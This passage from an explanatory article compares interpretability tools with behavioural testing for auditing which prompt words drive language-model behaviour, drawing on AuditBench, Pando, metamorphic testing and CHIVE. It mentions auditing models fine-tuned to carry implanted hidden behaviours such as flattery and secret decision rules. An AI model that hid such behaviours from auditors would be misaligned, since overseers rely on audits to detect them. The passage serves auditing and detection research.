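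### The internal tools that AuditBench tested

AuditBench is weak evidence about attention, gradients and probes, because none of its five internal tools was an attention score, a gradient attribution or a trained probe:

- **Two steering tools** add a vector to the model's activations and show the altered answer beside the normal one. One vector encourages honesty and the other encourages disclosure.
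- **Sparse autoencoders** split an activation into many features, each with a short description.
- **The logit lens** applies the model's final output matrix to an earlier layer, to see which tokens that layer favours.
- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The steering vectors resemble the simplest linear probes, since both can come from the difference between activations on contrasting texts. But steering uses that difference to change the model's answer rather than to predict a property.

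The agent also had to name a behaviour rather than the tokens that caused it. It could identify flattery without knowing which word prompted any particular compliment. An attribution method that correctly identified every word behind one answer might still not reveal that the model flatters everyone. AuditBench therefore can't show whether prompting is better than attention or gradients at finding the words a model depends on.

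Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) address that question more directly in *Pando*. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model 720 times, each time to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Every input described something, such as a car, in ten labelled fields, and the rule used between one and four of them. An agent saw ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus one tool's output for those inputs. It guessed the rule, and another model applied the guess to 90 new inputs. The table gives the results for models that had not learned to explain their decisions. The F1 scores measure how well the fields in the guessed rule match those in the hidden rule.

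| Information given with the ten answers | Accuracy on new inputs | F1 for the fields |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| RelP, a form of relevance propagation | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| None, but a program searches all rules of the right form | 77.1% | 68.0% |

Gradients helped much more with finding the right fields than with predicting the answers, because the agent still had to guess the thresholds in the rule. The other internal tools added almost nothing. Zhong and colleagues also let an AI agent look for improvements for about 25 hours. It tried and discarded many ideas, including attention weights.

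Behavioural testing was at a disadvantage because the agent couldn't choose its inputs. An auditor who can choose them would change one field at a time and see which changes reverse the answer. RelP's advantage was about 10 points with three examples and shrank with more examples. The last row of the table shows that a program can recover much of the accuracy gain without internal access by making better use of the same ten answers, although it had to be given the form of the rule. Gradients therefore seem most useful when each run of the model is expensive or the auditor has few examples.

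### Attribution scores as a guide to testing

Gradients and other scores can also help an auditor decide which words to change first, an idea Chen and Besenk (2026) tested in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*. Metamorphic testing checks whether a model gives consistent answers to related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. For example, a model fails if replacing "superb" with "good" in a film review changes its label from positive to negative.

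Chen and Besenk used four small classifiers: DistilBERT, BART-large, and two versions of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The classifiers labelled film reviews, news articles and software reports from GitHub. The researchers selected the word to change using integrated gradients, an attention-based score, occlusion or random choice. A larger language model then weakened or removed that word, or worked a distracting word into the text. They compared these rewrites with simple rules that deleted the chosen word or inserted a distracting word at the start or at a random position. They counted a changed label as a verified failure only if the new text passed automatic checks of its meaning and fluency.

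These checks removed most of the apparent failures. Deleting the word with the highest occlusion score from film reviews changed DistilBERT's label 17.57% of the time, but only 1.71% of the altered reviews both changed the label and passed the checks. The meaning check was fairly reliable, since human judges agreed that the correct label was unchanged in 94.7% of the examples that passed it.

Occlusion found the most failures in the first comparison of scores, so Chen and Besenk used it for the main test.

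| Change by the language model | Verified failures, guided | Verified failures, random choice | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken or remove a word | 4.63% | 3.91% | 0.30 to 1.17 points |
| Add a distracting word | 2.76% | 2.67% | −0.22 to 0.40 points |

Guidance exposed more failures in 11 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset when the language model weakened or removed a word. It made no clear difference for added words. Chen and Besenk's headline result is 2.30 times as many failures as "heuristic mutation strategies", which matches the average rate for guided rewriting (3.70%) divided by the average for the three simple rules (1.61%). Guidance alone raised the failure rate by a factor of only 1.18, so most of the increase comes from better rewriting.

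The result also provides little evidence about internal scores. Occlusion is itself a behavioural test, and it had an advantage in the first comparison, which deleted the top-scoring word and checked whether the label changed. Integrated gradients and attention might have been better guides to a different kind of change, but the main test didn't include either method.

The tests still found shortcuts that a developer would want to know about. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the category the model assigned to the article. Removing the word "bug" from a software report changed the model's label even when the rest of the text clearly described an error.

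### Words that the scores miss

Guided testing alone can miss words that the model depends on, because the auditor tests only the words that score highest. Suppose an auditor scores a 60-word prompt and replaces only the six highest-scoring words. If "Jamal" ranks 20th, the auditor never tests whether replacing it changes the output. All six tests may find real effects, which makes the scores look trustworthy, but they can't show whether the model also depends on any of the other 54 words.

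The auditor can reduce this risk by also testing words chosen at random from the other 54. In Chen and Besenk's main test, choosing words at random found failures at 84% of the rate of guided choice when the language model weakened or removed a word. If three of the 54 words matter, a random ten will include at least one 47% of the time. Finding one would show the auditor that the scores missed a word that matters and that the remaining words need testing too.

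Finding no dependence on ten randomly chosen words is only weak reassurance. Even if 12 of the 54 words mattered, the sample would miss all of them about 6% of the time. It would also miss any particular word, such as "Jamal", 81% of the time. The auditor should therefore use random words to look for dependences that nobody has thought of, and separately test names, pronouns and other words that ought to be irrelevant, whatever their scores.

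### Starting from behaviour

Auditors can also start with the model's answers and look for the words in the prompt that led to them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this with a system called CHIVE. It collects 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, generates new answers and measures how often the behaviour remains. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2.

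In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code with two parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. CHIVE found this dependence without using attribution scores, and nobody had suspected those words in advance.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether internal tools could help another AI agent predict which edits would change an answer. With activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, the agent did no better than when it read the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned the relevant words and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the language-based tool's descriptions included a causal link in only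 0.6% of cases.

They suggest that internal tools do better on fine-tuned models because an implanted behaviour can show up as a concept absent from the prompt. When a model misreads "max" and "min", the cause is already in the prompt, so the tools show no unexpected concept. If they are right, AuditBench may overstate how much these tools help with ordinary models. This experiment left out attention, gradients and probes, and it didn't allow tools that change activations.

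Some researchers defend internal tools as a source of hypotheses to test later. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published successes of this kind and found that a language model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but an auditor should at least ask a language model for ideas before seeking internal access.

CHIVE can miss small effects because it relies on a language model to flag answers as strange. If the name "Jamal" makes a chatbot slightly more likely to recommend a guilty plea, each answer may still look reasonable. Comparing many answers can reveal such an effect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to propose possible biases, then tested whether each one changed decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Across seven models, it found effects of gender,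 race, religion and ethnicity that earlier researchers had identified, as well as previously unknown effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing. But this method can only find biases that a language model proposes.

### Which to do first

The table compares the two orders for a prompt of 60 different words, with three replacements per tested word and 40 answers per replacement. Both orders also need 40 answers to the original prompt.

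| | Internal scores first | Behavioural tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Access | gradients, attention weights or activations | the model's answers |
| Cost | one forward and one backward pass for a gradient, then 720 answers for six words, or 1,920 with ten random words added | 7,200 answers for every word |
| Likely to miss | words with low scores, including redundant ones | small effects, combinations of words and replacements that nobody tries |

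An auditor with only API access has to start with behavioural tests. With full access, the choice of tool depends mainly on the number of prompts. If there is a single widely used template, the auditor can test every word and avoid relying on scores from internal tools. Gradients take little enough compute to run on thousands of different prompts, and the auditor can use them to decide where to run a limited number of behavioural tests.

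Auditors can also use internal tools after a behavioural test. If replacing "Jamal" with another name changes the advice, a probe can suggest what the model infers from the name, and further swaps can test that explanation. If the first test finds no effect, a high gradient on the name is a reason to collect more answers or try other names.

Neither order helps if the relevant words never appear in the prompts. An auditor who tests the legal chatbot only with defendants called Connor and Greg could score and replace every word in those prompts without learning how the chatbot treats one called Jamal.
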